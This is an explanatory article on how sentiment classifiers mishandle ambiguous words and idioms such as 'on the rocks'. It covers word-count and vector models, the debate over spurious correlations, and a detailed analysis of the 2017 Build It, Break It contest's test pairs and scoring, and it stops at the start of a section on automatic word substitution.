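# Testing sentiment classifiers with ambiguous words and idioms

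## How a sentiment classifier learns the polarity of a word

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text as positive or negative. The label describes the writer's attitude to something, such as a film, a restaurant or a political candidate. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, mentions uses from marketing to politics. Researchers call the positive or negative direction of a judgment its polarity. Single words also have polarity, so "awful" is negative and "great" is positive. Some systems take the polarity of words from hand-made lists, but most classifiers learn it from examples. People label several thousand texts, and a learning algorithm finds which wordings go with which label.

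This works well for "awful", but "rocks" is harder. It is praise in "this film rocks", a plain noun in a documentary about geology, and part of an idiom in "their marriage is on the rocks", where "on the rocks" means "in trouble". An idiom is a fixed expression whose figurative meaning can't be worked out from its words. If almost every training sentence with "rocks" is enthusiastic praise, the training data are skewed for that word, and the classifier may treat it as praise everywhere. A test can expose this mistake with a sentence that uses the word in another way. The "rocks" example dates back to a 2017 contest. Whether such a test catches a given classifier depends a good deal on how the classifier represents a word.

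### The film reviews

Much of the research uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, split the sentences into 215,154 nested phrases. Three paid judges rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive, and the positions are grouped into five classes. For the simpler task of telling positive from negative, researchers drop the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, which leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for the final test.

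The judges saw phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not sway them. This is sensible for most phrases, but it causes a problem for ambiguous words, meaning words whose senses or uses can differ in polarity. A judge who sees only "rocks" has to guess how it is used or leave the slider at neutral. Labels for whole sentences don't have this problem, and tests with ambiguous words need sentence labels anyway.

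The collection also has fewer than 7,000 training sentences, so most words appear only a handful of times, and a few reviewers' habits can make a word look strongly positive.

### Counting words

The simplest classifiers count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With n = 1, the text becomes a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs but not the word order. Naive Bayes, the standard method of this kind, gives each word a weight that depends on how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other, and adds up the weights. If the classes are equally large, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts.

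Suppose, as an invented example, that "rocks" occurs in 45 positive and 5 negative training sentences, and "tedious" in 2 positive and 8 negative ones. The classifier must label the sentence "After twenty tedious minutes the plot is on the rocks". Assume that all the other words are equally common in both classes, so they don't affect the label.

- "rocks": ln(45/5) = +2.20
- "tedious": ln(2/8) = −1.39
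- sum: +0.81

A sum of 0.81 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.81), or 69%, that the sentence is positive, although it is clearly negative. Adding one to each count, the usual correction for small counts, raises the probability slightly, to 72%, because it shrinks the weight of the rarer word more.

The classifier is working as intended, since nine out of ten training sentences containing "rocks" were positive. One more word as negative as "tedious" would lower the probability to 36% and correct the label. A skewed word therefore causes errors mostly in short sentences with little other evidence, because the other words in a long review usually outweigh it. A classifier can have a good overall score and still have many skewed weights.

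Longer n-grams help somewhat. In *Baselines and bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) found that adding bigrams, pairs of adjacent words, consistently improved results on sentiment tasks. On the treebank, Socher and colleagues measured 81.8% accuracy for Naive Bayes with single words and 83.1% with bigrams. A classifier with longer n-grams could in principle store "on the rocks" as a separate negative item, but only if the expression occurred in its training data. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the standard approach is to ignore items that did not occur in training, in which case the result depends only on the +2.20 for "rocks".

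Two-word windows capture little of the effect of negation. When Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences, the bigram classifier switched from positive to negative on only four of them (19%).

### One vector for each word

Neural networks replace the single weight with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so a network can apply what it has learned about "superb" to a rarer word like "sublime". In older networks, each word has one vector, however many senses it has.

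What does that one vector contain? Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked this out for vectors that come from the company words keep in a large corpus. Imagine that someone marks every occurrence of a word with its sense and trains a separate vector for each sense. Under the paper's statistical model of text, the ordinary vector v then approaches a weighted average of the sense vectors as the corpus grows. For two senses with f1 and f2 occurrences:

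v ≈ f1/(f1 + f2) · v1 + f2/(f1 + f2) · v2

They tested the prediction by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and training again. With up to a thousand merged pairs, the merged words' GloVe vectors (a common type of word vector) pointed in almost the direction the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 30,000 pairs, the similarity fell to 0.77.

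The formula makes the vector for "rocks" depend on how often the word is used in each sense. If nine occurrences in ten are praise and the rest refer to stone, the praise sense gets nine times the weight of the stone sense. These frequencies come from the corpus used to train the vectors, so an encyclopedia would give the stone sense more weight than a set of fan reviews would. The networks of Socher and colleagues learned their vectors from the treebank itself, starting from random numbers, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but they still had only one vector per word.

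How well a network does with such vectors depends on how it combines them. Averaging them, which ignores word order, gave 80.1% on the treebank, lower than plain counting. The best model in the same paper, the Recursive Neural Tensor Network, works up the sentence's grammatical tree. It merges the vectors of two neighbouring parts into a vector for the phrase, merges that with the next part, and so on to the top. It multiplies the two vectors' entries as well as adding them, so "not" can change the effect of "good" instead of just adding a negative amount. It reached 85.4%, and it got 71% of the negated positive sentences right, compared with 19% for bigrams. "Rocks" still enters every tree with the same vector, so the merging steps have to correct its lean when that lean is wrong. They can learn to do this only from training sentences in which the lean was wrong, and the invented data set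 has five of those.

### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, remove that restriction. Each layer recomputes every word's vector by mixing in information from the other words in the sentence, so "rocks" gets a different vector after "this film" than after "on the". Developers first train the model on a large amount of unlabelled text, which includes idioms that don't appear in film reviews. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples.

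Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found reasons to doubt that transformers of that period solved the problem. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the positive/negative version of the treebank and kept only sentences that the models labelled correctly, with equal numbers in each class. When they shuffled the words in these sentences, 84% of the predictions stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. The polarity of one salient word also predicted the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time.

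Pham and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction by masking words and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. For sentiment and three other tasks, the contributions hardly changed when the surrounding words were out of order. They concluded that fine-tuning had made the word vectors much less sensitive to context. This inference is indirect, because masking measures a word's influence on the output without examining the vectors.

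The shuffling result also has a less surprising explanation. One of the shuffled sentences contains "thrilling", "film" and "performances" in scrambled order, and most people would also guess "positive". Film reviews are full of sentences where a word or two reveals the sentiment, so fine-tuning on them does little to make a model use anything else. The finding therefore reflects the data more than a limit of transformers. Still, about a sixth of the correct predictions changed after shuffling, so word order had some effect. These models were also small by present standards. They were able to distinguish different uses of "rocks", but good scores on the treebank are weak evidence that they did.

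### A test for skewed words, and a dispute

How lopsided must a word's counts be before anyone should worry? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a simple statistic:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label, which is one half for two equal classes. In the invented "rocks" example, p is 45/50 = 0.9 and z = 0.4/√(0.25/50) = 5.66, so the observed share is 5.66 standard errors above an even split.

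Testing a whole vocabulary will produce some large values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. Gardner and colleagues corrected for 28,000 words at a 1% significance level, which gives a z threshold of about 5. "Rocks" exceeds this threshold. "Tedious", with 8 negative occurrences out of 10, has a z of only 1.9, although most people would call it the more dependable sign of sentiment. The normal approximation is also shaky with only ten occurrences. The statistic measures how sure one can be that a lean exists, not how large or harmful it is. A word with 50 occurrences needs about 85% of them in one class to reach the threshold, while a word with 5,000 needs only 53.5%.

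Those weak associations can matter too. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, "for" and "to" were the two words with the highest z for one of the labels. When Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned transformer single words as input, the probability of the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for high-z words than for low-z words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in context.

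They also modelled how skew arises. Suppose text starts out balanced, and whoever collects it discards each negative sentence containing "rocks" with probability r. The share of positives among the remaining "rocks" sentences is then 1/(2 − r). For this share to be 90%, r must be about 0.89. The share does not depend on n, so collecting more text in the same way makes the skew easier to detect but does not remove it.

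Gardner and colleagues argue more broadly that, in language understanding, "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". "Amazing" can occur under negation, in sarcasm or in metaphor, so a competent speaker always considers the context and never decides from the word alone. If the aim is to test understanding, then, no single word should predict the label. They acknowledge that a system that only has to sort film reviews well benefits from using "amazing" as a clue.

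Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this lumps together two kinds of correlation. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive labels in the data. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is an accident of who wrote the reviews and will fail on other reviewers, while the one with "amazing" comes from what the word means.

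Eisenstein makes this point precise with a toy grammar of three-part sentences: a thing, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. A number α sets how strongly the grammar ties pizza to praise and sushi to complaint. If the grammar's categories translate cleanly into words, the share of positive sentences among those about pizza is (1 + α)/2, so α = 0.8 gives "pizza" the same 90% as the invented "rocks", though pizza has no effect on the sentiment. Setting α to zero removes this correlation. But the verb and adjective would both be uninformative only if half of all positive sentences negated a bad word ("wasn't disappointing") and half of all negative ones negated a good word, and people don't write that way. Eisenstein concludes that some correlation between words and labels is nearly unavoidable, and that finding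 the harmful ones requires knowledge of the task.

Researchers can also produce the "pizza" kind of association on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative, and the model learned to predict "positive" whenever a review mentioned ambiance.

"Rocks" doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument. In "this film rocks" the word is the reason for the label, so the correlation is legitimate by Eisenstein's standard, but relying on it produces the wrong answer for the tedious plot. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from those that affect the label but can still mislead a model, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. This seems the right view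 for building tests. Eisenstein has the better case about which correlations to remove from a data set, but a legitimate correlation can still lead to errors in particular sentences, so Gardner and colleagues' demand that a classifier use the context still stands.

A skew in the data also doesn't show whether a given classifier relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for this in *UNMASK*. They have a language model propose surface patterns, use a statistical test to keep those that correlate with a label, and edit each remaining pattern out of real examples without changing their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. They found no exploited patterns with BERT and RoBERTa on sentiment data. This result probably has little bearing on "rocks", because the method looks for patterns with no logical role in the task,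 and words of praise do have one.

### Three sources of error

Several different problems hide behind the observation that a classifier got a word wrong.

Some words have several senses. "Sick" can mean ill, disgusting or, in slang, excellent, and "rocks" can be a verb of praise or a plural noun. The classifier has to identify the sense, which neighbouring words often make clear.

A word with only one sense can still change polarity depending on what it describes. *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002) gives the example of "unpredictable", which is bad in "unpredictable steering" but may be good in "unpredictable plot". Even a perfect dictionary of senses would not help, because the word means the same thing in both phrases and people simply want different things from cars and films. Turney's system therefore scored pairs of words by how much more often they appeared on the web near "excellent"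 than near "poor". It labelled 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews. One review it got wrong gave *Pearl Harbor* five stars and said the reviewer "had a sick feeling, knowing what was coming". The system scored "sick feeling" as strongly negative because the feeling itself is unpleasant, although mentioning it in a review of a war film is close to praise.

Choosing the right sense of "rocks" doesn't help a classifier with "the plot is on the rocks", because stones are not negative either. The whole expression carries the negative judgment, so the classifier has to know the expression. Storing it as one negative unit would still leave the phrase ambiguous, because the classifier also has to recognize literal uses such as "the seals lay on the rocks". Eisenstein notes in a footnote that multiword expressions can behave like single words, and that there is no reason in principle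 to suspect spurious correlations only in single words.

A classifier's failure on "unpredictable steering" does not show that it cannot tell word senses apart.

### Substitutions that keep the label and substitutions that change it

Most of the tests replace a word or phrase in a sentence and check how the classifier responds. If "the pizza was amazing" becomes "the movie was amazing", the prediction should stay the same, but if it becomes "the pizza was greasy", the prediction should flip. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the first an invariance test and the second a sensitivity test, and recommends that a sensitivity test make the smallest change that flips the true label.

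A classifier that treats "rocks" as praise everywhere will pass an invariance test that changes "this film rocks" to "this album rocks". Exposing the fault requires a substitution that changes the correct label. A classifier that changes its prediction after every edit would pass many sensitivity tests simply because they expect a change. Whoever builds a test therefore has to settle the correct label of the new sentence first, which requires a person who understands the sentence.

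There is a statistical case for using both edits that flip the label and edits that keep it. Gardner and colleagues showed, under independence assumptions that they call unrealistic, that the practical way for edits to remove skew from a data set is to flip the label about half the time. They then examined two sets of edited texts from earlier work. In a set of yes/no questions, the edits flipped the label in a little under half of the cases for a typical word, and almost all the skew was gone. In a set of film reviews, every edit had flipped the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals because words that the editors left alone were now skewed toward the opposite label.

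Pairing each original sentence with its edited version avoids this problem. Two sentences that differ in one small, deliberate change form a minimal pair, and anything they share has the same weight in both. For a classifier that counts single words, "this band rocks" and "this band is on the rocks" differ only in the words "is on the". Those words have almost no weight, so with the invented counts the classifier must label both sentences positive.

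## The 2017 Build It, Break It contest: hand-written test pairs and their scoring

Build It, Break It: The Language Edition was a 2017 contest in which some teams built sentiment classifiers and others wrote minimal pairs to make them fail. The idea came from a workshop panel the year before, where the moderator, Chris Dyer, claimed that he could think up a failing example for any linguistically naive model. Most of the panelists agreed. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) blame this weakness on the usual way of training and testing. When the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences, a construction that is rare in one set is also rare in the other, so a classifier can get it wrong and still score almost as well. They organised the contest partly to collect sentences that are unusual compared with the training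 data but that a reasonable classifier should still get right.

### Three phases

In the first phase, the builders trained their classifiers. The organisers gave them the Stanford Sentiment Treebank without its neutral sentences, which they could use for training if they wished. The builders then used their classifiers to label 500 new sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and the organisers published these predictions so that the breakers could look for weaknesses.

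In the second phase, the breakers wrote their pairs. Each pair consisted of a sentence from another set of about 500 review sentences and a slightly edited version of it. The breakers had no predictions for this second set, so they had to guess which originals the classifiers would label correctly. They also supplied the correct label for both sentences in each pair. The timetable allowed one week between the release of the predictions and the deadline.

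In the third phase, the organisers shuffled all the sentences together and sent them to the builders, who ran their classifiers on them without further changes. A parallel task on answering questions about a sentence attracted one breaker team and no outside builder, so only the sentiment results matter.

### The classifiers and the breakers

Contestants submitted only three of the six sentiment classifiers. Cho (2017) designed one of them, Strawman, to be as naive as possible. It learns a vector for each of the 100,000 most frequent words and bigrams, averages the vectors for a sentence, and feeds the average into a small neural network. The system averages the probabilities from five copies of this model, each trained from a different random starting point. Training one copy took 10 to 20 minutes on a laptop.

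The other two came from the University of Melbourne. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, used convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides learned detectors along the sentence, here over windows of three, four and five words, and keeps each detector's strongest response. The team trained one network on the treebank's rated phrases and the other only on whole sentences.

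The organisers added three more classifiers for comparison: the Recursive Neural Tensor Network of Socher and colleagues; the DCNN, a convolutional network from Oxford; and a linear classifier that counts runs of up to three words, listed in the results as "bag-of-ngrams". None of the six classifiers was a transformer, so each gave a word the same starting representation in every sentence.

Two builders foresaw trouble with skewed words and idioms. Cho wrote that any expression of more than two words whose meaning does not come from its parts would easily fool Strawman. The idiom "on the rocks" is one such expression. Li and colleagues suspected that their sentence-trained network had learned to treat phrases like "the performance is" as strongly positive, because they occur more often in positive training sentences than in negative ones.

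Four teams produced test pairs. The teams from Utrecht University and Ohio State University wrote theirs by hand. The Melbourne team, whose paper is the source of the "on the rocks" example, generated its pairs automatically and then checked them. The fourth team, from the company VTeX in Vilnius, trained a network to reproduce film-review sentences, then retrained copies of it on only positive or only negative sentences, hoping the copies would make a sentence more positive or more negative. Half of the output contained gaps for unknown words, and much of the rest was unchanged. That left about 150 altered sentences, from which the team picked 100 by hand.

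### What a pair is meant to isolate

*Build It, Break It*, the University of Maryland's instructions for contestants, includes an example of a poor pair. Changing "Every actor in this movie is horrible" to "Every actor in this movie is wonderful" reverses the sentiment, but even a crude classifier would label both sentences correctly. The better example changes "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are positive, but "mad" often means angry or insane, so a classifier that relies on the word's usual polarity may label the second sentence negative.

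A pair breaks a classifier if the classifier labels only one of the two sentences correctly, whether that is the original or the edited one. To check that an edit is small enough, the instructions suggest that breakers ask whether they would know what to conclude about the classifier's abilities if it handled one sentence and not the other.

By that standard the "mad" pair is good but not perfect, because the edit also removes "love". A classifier might get the second sentence wrong because the strongest evidence of praise is gone, not because it treats "mad" as negative. A third sentence such as "I'm all for this movie!" would help separate these explanations, since it also lacks "love" but doesn't contain "mad".

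The contest also counted two opposite faults together as breaks. The classifier either changed its prediction although the edit left the correct label the same, as in the "mad" pair, or kept its prediction although the edit reversed the label.

### Utrecht's pairs: "emotional pain" and "hilarious"

Two of the Utrecht pairs depend on the polarity a word takes on in context. The original sentence in the first pair praises a director who "forges moments of staggering emotional power". In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017) changed "power" to "pain" and kept the positive label, since a film that makes its audience feel pain may be very good. The original sentence in the second pair says that someone called Bettis has "a smoldering, humorless intensity that's unnerving". They labelled this sentence negative, changed "unnerving" to "hilarious", and labelled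 the result positive.

The organisers published each classifier's predictions for both pairs:

| | "emotional power" | "emotional pain" | "unnerving" | "hilarious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakers' label | + | + | − | + |
| Strawman | + | − | − | + |
| Phrase-trained CNN | + | + | − | + |
| Bag-of-ngrams | + | − | + | + |
| Sentence-trained CNN | + | + | − | − |
| DCNN | + | + | + | + |
| Tensor network | − | − | − | − |

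The "emotional pain" pair broke two of the six systems, Strawman and bag-of-ngrams. Both rely on single words and short runs of words, and Ettinger and colleagues remark that one would expect such systems to have trouble with "pain". The three convolutional networks labelled both sentences correctly. The tensor network labelled both incorrectly, which does not count as a break.

The second pair broke four of the six classifiers. Bag-of-ngrams and the DCNN labelled both sentences positive and got the original wrong, while the sentence-trained CNN and the tensor network labelled both negative and got the edited version wrong. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers are not sensitive to the difference in sentiment between "unnerving" and "hilarious" here. That seems a fair description, but it doesn't explain which other words decided the label. "Humorless" may have made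 some of them lean negative, but testing that would require another pair.

Strawman was one of the two classifiers that handled this pair correctly. "Hilarious" is normally a word of praise and "unnerving" normally isn't, so a system that relies on the usual polarity of words gets this pair right, and it gets "emotional pain" wrong for the same reason. The pair is therefore a poor test of whether a classifier uses context.

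Neither pair tests word senses. "Pain" means the same thing in good and bad reviews, but causing it counts in the film's favour in one and against it in the other. Turney ran into the same problem with "sick feeling" in the review of *Pearl Harbor*. "Mad" does have different senses, but the organisers used it only as an illustration.

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil made a similar point with "funny". In their original sentence, a film is funnier than expected because of its "sharp dialogue and detailed observations". In the edited version, it is funnier than expected because the dialogue is horrible and the acting abysmal, so the audience is laughing at the film. Keeping the word and changing its context is close to what a test of an ambiguous word needs. But "horrible" and "abysmal" are negative on their own, so a classifier can label the new sentence correctly while still treating "funnier" as praise.

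Another of their edits avoids this problem. It changes "More of the same...", a complaint in a film review, to "more of the same, please!", a request from a satisfied viewer. The only new word is "please", but the polarity of the whole expression changes. Many of the classifiers did badly on the second version.

The Utrecht team found that most errors came from words that convey a speaker's attitude but are neither positive nor negative by themselves, such as "too", "enough", "hardly" or "finally". When they changed "Munich is more measured and classy than Spielberg's action-adventures" to "hardly more measured and classy", only about half of the classifiers recognised the new sentence as negative.

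### Ohio State's lexical changes

The Ohio State team submitted 99 pairs. *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) sorts the team's edits into four groups: grammar and word structure, meaning, pragmatics (what a speaker implies without stating it) and world knowledge. The meaning group includes purely lexical changes, in which a single word or expression carries the sentiment.

In one original sentence, a reviewer complains that the makers of a film had read Roger Ebert's glossary of movie clichés and "took every cliche in there". In the edited version they "avoided every cliche", which turns the complaint into praise. All six classifiers misclassified the edited sentence. The team's definition makes this a lexical edit, but "avoided" works much like a negation because it reverses the value of what follows. The errors may therefore come more from how the classifiers combine words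 than from how they represent the meaning of "avoided".

In a few sentences, Mahler and colleagues changed the genre of the film. A review of *The Break-Up* calls it "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" and describes spending 105 minutes with two unpleasant, miserable people. The edited version calls it "a grimly compelling horror film" and keeps the misery, which suits a horror film. Five of the six classifiers got this one wrong, even though the edit also replaced "excuse" with the clearly favourable "compelling". The unpleasant words in the rest of the sentence probably outweighed "compelling".

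Another pair changes "fresh new work can be done in the horror genre" to "dull new work can be done in the horror genre". The team listed it under sarcasm, although the edit only replaces one adjective. The pair broke four classifiers. Strawman, bag-of-ngrams and the DCNN labelled both versions positive, and the phrase-trained CNN labelled both negative. Since a word as plain as "dull" can fail to change a label, an error on a word with several senses isn't necessarily caused by choosing the wrong sense. The classifier may have given that position in the sentence too little weight.

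Of the 99 pairs, 72 broke more than half of the classifiers. Although these examples suggest that lexical edits work well, eight of the other 27 pairs were lexical. Another seven relied on world knowledge, so Mahler and colleagues suggested that such nuances may be less difficult for classifiers than they had supposed. Pragmatic edits had the highest break rate of the four groups, and world-knowledge edits had the lowest.

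The eight failures are a good reason not to assume that word meaning is the hardest target, but they do not give a failure rate for lexical edits, which also depends on how many lexical edits succeeded. The Utrecht results for "hardly" and "enough" support the same caution, as does a similar edit by the Ohio State team. That team broke all six classifiers by changing "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which kept the main adjective.

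All 12 of Ohio State's pairs in which both sentences had the same label were also among the 27 failures. The "mad" pair is of this kind. A classifier that ignores the edit passes such a pair if it got the original right. Mahler and colleagues noticed this problem in a pair where they had added "not" to "This is one of the worst movies of the year" and kept the negative label. No classifier broke on it, but the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers had understood the sentence or had just reacted to "worst". They wrote that in hindsight they should have left such pairs out.

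Some of the successes are also hard to interpret. Both of the team's pairs with scare quotes broke all six classifiers, for example when "Russell is terrific" became "Russell is 'terrific'". But Cho had removed quotation marks from Strawman's training text, so Strawman could not learn what they do. Its failure on these pairs is therefore a result of text cleaning and isn't evidence of how it handles sarcasm. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected the same cause when every classifier ignored an "A+" at the end of a review.

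Mahler and colleagues did no significance tests because the classifiers had all labelled the same sentences, so the results were not independent, and because the team did not know whether its examples were typical of difficult sentences in real reviews. They also found it hard to write many pairs for one construction or idiom, since few of the available sentences had a suitable place for it, so most of the lexical examples are single cases. Ettinger and colleagues observed that the classifiers tended to fail together, so several classifiers failing on the same pair adds less evidence than it might seem to.

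### The breaker score

The organisers wanted to reward teams for breaking good classifiers, so they weighted each break by the strength of the classifier. The score of breaker team j was

score(j) = (1/N) · Σᵢ accᵢ · break(i, j)/|Dⱼ|

Here N is the number of classifiers, accᵢ is the accuracy of classifier i, break(i, j) is the number of team j's examples that break classifier i, and |Dⱼ| is the number of examples team j submitted. Utrecht had the highest published score, 31.17, followed by Ohio State with 28.66, Melbourne with 19.28 and VTeX with 7.48.

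Ettinger and colleagues define the weight, accᵢ, as accuracy on the 500 sentences from the first phase, but Li and colleagues and the Ohio State team describe it as the classifier's F1 on the original sentences in each team's pairs. F1 combines the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there with the share of texts in that class that the classifier finds. Its maximum is 1.

The published scores fit the second description. If the weight were a classifier's accuracy on one common set of sentences, dividing a team's score by its average break rate should give almost the same number for every team. The results are about 0.84 for Utrecht, 0.79 for Ohio State and 0.75 for Melbourne, which are the average F1 values that Li and colleagues list for the teams' original sentences. Part of Utrecht's lead over Melbourne therefore came from choosing original sentences on which the classifiers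 scored higher.

### Why 72.6% and 36.3% are the same result

Mahler and colleagues report that their pairs broke the classifiers 72.6% of the time on average. The table by Li and colleagues lists rates from 34% to 39% for the same pairs, depending on the classifier, with an average of 36.3%. The two averages agree if the table counts each broken pair once but divides by the number of sentences, which is twice the number of pairs.

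Ohio State's 99 pairs contain 198 sentences. The table gives 34.84% for the DCNN, which nearly matches 69 broken pairs divided by 198 sentences (34.85%), so the DCNN broke on 69 of the 99 pairs, or 69.7%. The same conversion for all six classifiers gives 70, 70, 76, 78, 69 and 68 broken pairs, an average of 71.8 out of 99, or 72.6%.

This is a reconstruction from the published figures, since none of the papers explains the denominator, but several numbers support it. Cho mentions that the gap of about one percentage point between Strawman and the best classifier was six cases. The exact gap is 1.04 points, and six is 1.04% of about 577. The percentages for the other teams convert to whole numbers of broken pairs if Utrecht submitted 49 pairs and VTeX 97. Adding the 42 pairs Melbourne reported and Ohio State's 99 gives 287 pairs, or 574 sentences, and for every classifier the four teams' counts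 add up to the published total.

| Classifier | Utrecht (49 pairs) | Ohio State (99) | Melbourne (42) | VTeX (97) | All (287) | Break rate per pair | F1 on all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-trained CNN | 33 | 70 | 19 | 18 | 140 | 48.8% | 0.518 |
| Bag-of-ngrams | 36 | 76 | 17 | 13 | 142 | 49.5% | 0.510 |
| DCNN | 36 | 69 | 18 | 21 | 144 | 50.2% | 0.483 |
| Strawman | 39 | 70 | 19 | 18 | 146 | 50.9% | 0.528 |
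| Tensor network | 36 | 68 | 23 | 22 | 149 | 51.9% | 0.457 |
| Sentence-trained CNN | 39 | 78 | 33 | 14 | 164 | 57.1% | 0.490 |
| Average break rate per pair | 74.5% | 72.6% | 51.2% | 18.2% | | | |

Strawman failed on 146 of the 287 test pairs, or 50.9%, but the organisers' results list it with 25.43% broken test cases. The published percentage is half as large because it divides by twice the number of pairs, so even a classifier that failed on every pair would be listed at 50%. The breaker scores are halved too, and Utrecht's 31.17 would be about 62 if the formula divided by pairs. Correcting this doubles all four teams' scores and leaves their ranking unchanged.

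Results varied much more between teams than between classifiers. The two hand-written sets broke the average classifier on nearly three quarters of their pairs, and VTeX's generated set on fewer than one in five. Five of the six classifiers are within nine pairs of each other. The exception is the sentence-trained CNN, which fell behind mainly on the Melbourne pairs. It failed on 33 of those 42 because the Melbourne team had used it as a practice target.

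### Wrong twice, but not broken

Suppose three classifiers each label ten pairs. The first gets every sentence right. The second gets every original right and every edited sentence wrong. The third gets all twenty sentences wrong. The second has a break rate of 100%, but the third ties with the perfect first classifier at 0%, because a break requires exactly one correct label in a pair.

In the contest, the tensor network had the fewest breaks on Ohio State's pairs, 68 of 99, but the lowest F1 of all six classifiers on the full set of sentences. Mahler and colleagues attributed the mismatch to pairs on which the tensor network and the DCNN got both sentences wrong. In most of these cases the networks seem to have answered "neutral", a label that the contest did not allow and that therefore always counted as an error. The two networks would probably have broken more often if forced to choose.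 Strawman had the best F1 but only the fourth-best break rate. Counting the pairs on which a classifier got both sentences right would have shown the difference.

Leaving out double errors is sensible because a classifier that fails on both "emotional power" and "emotional pain" evidently has a problem other than the word "pain", so the pair provides little evidence of how it handles that word. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to find the exact point at which a classifier begins to fail. A break is good evidence of such a point, but a weaker basis for grading the classifier.

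The break rate also depends on how many edits change the label, as 87 of the 99 in Ohio State's pairs did. A program that always answers "positive" would break on those 87 pairs and none of the other 12, a rate of 88%. A program that guesses at random would break on about half of any set of pairs. The pooled rates are also around 50%, but this is because they combine two difficult sets with an easy one. The average rate on Ohio State's pairs was 72.6%, well above the rate for guessing, because the classifiers usually got one sentence right and then gave the same answer after the edit.

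### Labels from an interested party

The breakers chose the correct labels, although their own scores depended on them. The organisers collected additional labels from paid online workers so that teams could check for large disagreements, but the scoring used the breakers' labels. Ettinger and colleagues later reviewed the pairs and found that some labels were questionable and that some edits had changed the original sentence too much for the pair to count as minimal.

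Staliūnaitė and Bonfil decided on a label by asking whether they would watch the film after reading the comment and whether the comment was likely to come with five stars. They warned that other people might judge differently. They wrote that a reviewer could use "emotional pain" either to praise a film or to ridicule it, yet the test pair needed a single label.

One disputed label can reverse a pair's results. A pair breaks a classifier when exactly one of the classifier's two predictions is correct, so reversing the label of one sentence turns every break on that pair into a non-break and every non-break into a break, as long as the classifiers answer positive or negative. If "emotional pain" were labeled negative, Strawman and bag-of-ngrams would have both sentences right and the pair would break the other four classifiers, so it would seem that only the simplest systems can handle it.

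An Ohio State pair has the same problem. In the original sentence, a "quirky, snarky contemporary fairy tale could have been a family blockbuster", which the team labelled negative. They changed "could" to "should" and labelled it positive, presumably because a film that should have been a hit deserved to be one. Five of the six classifiers classified the new sentence as negative. But it can just as well be read as a complaint that the film wasted its chances, in which case the five were right. Ettinger and colleagues proposed that outside judges check the labels in a future contest, at least for pairs that a builder or another breaker disputes.

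## Automatic word substitution and the "on the rocks" example

The Melbourne team generated its test pairs with a program because human judgments are expensive. Li and colleagues borrowed the idea from computer vision, where researchers make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises its error fastest. This doesn't carry over directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between "delight" and "thrill" in the way that a pixel can become a little brighter. A program that swaps words freely also soon produces nonsense. Their paper presents the "on the rocks" example as a promising idea and reports no result for it.

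### A small change that fools the classifier

The team wrote its aim as a formula, which the edited sentence should make as small as possible:

L(h(x), 1 − l) + α · distance(h(x), x)

Here x is the original sentence, l is its correct label (0 or 1) and h(x) is the edited sentence. L is the classifier's loss, which equals −ln p if the classifier gives a label the probability p. The formula uses the wrong label, 1 − l, so a low value means the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability even though the sentence has hardly changed. The number α sets how heavily the formula penalizes each change.

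The formula assumes that the edited sentence keeps its label. If an edit turns praise into a complaint, 1 − l becomes the correct label, and the formula favours sentences that the classifier labels correctly.

Li and colleagues first tried simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and becomes stricter about accepting bad ones as it goes on. It tended to produce sentences that made no sense to a human reader. They then split the task into choosing which words to change and finding replacements for them.

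### Choosing the words

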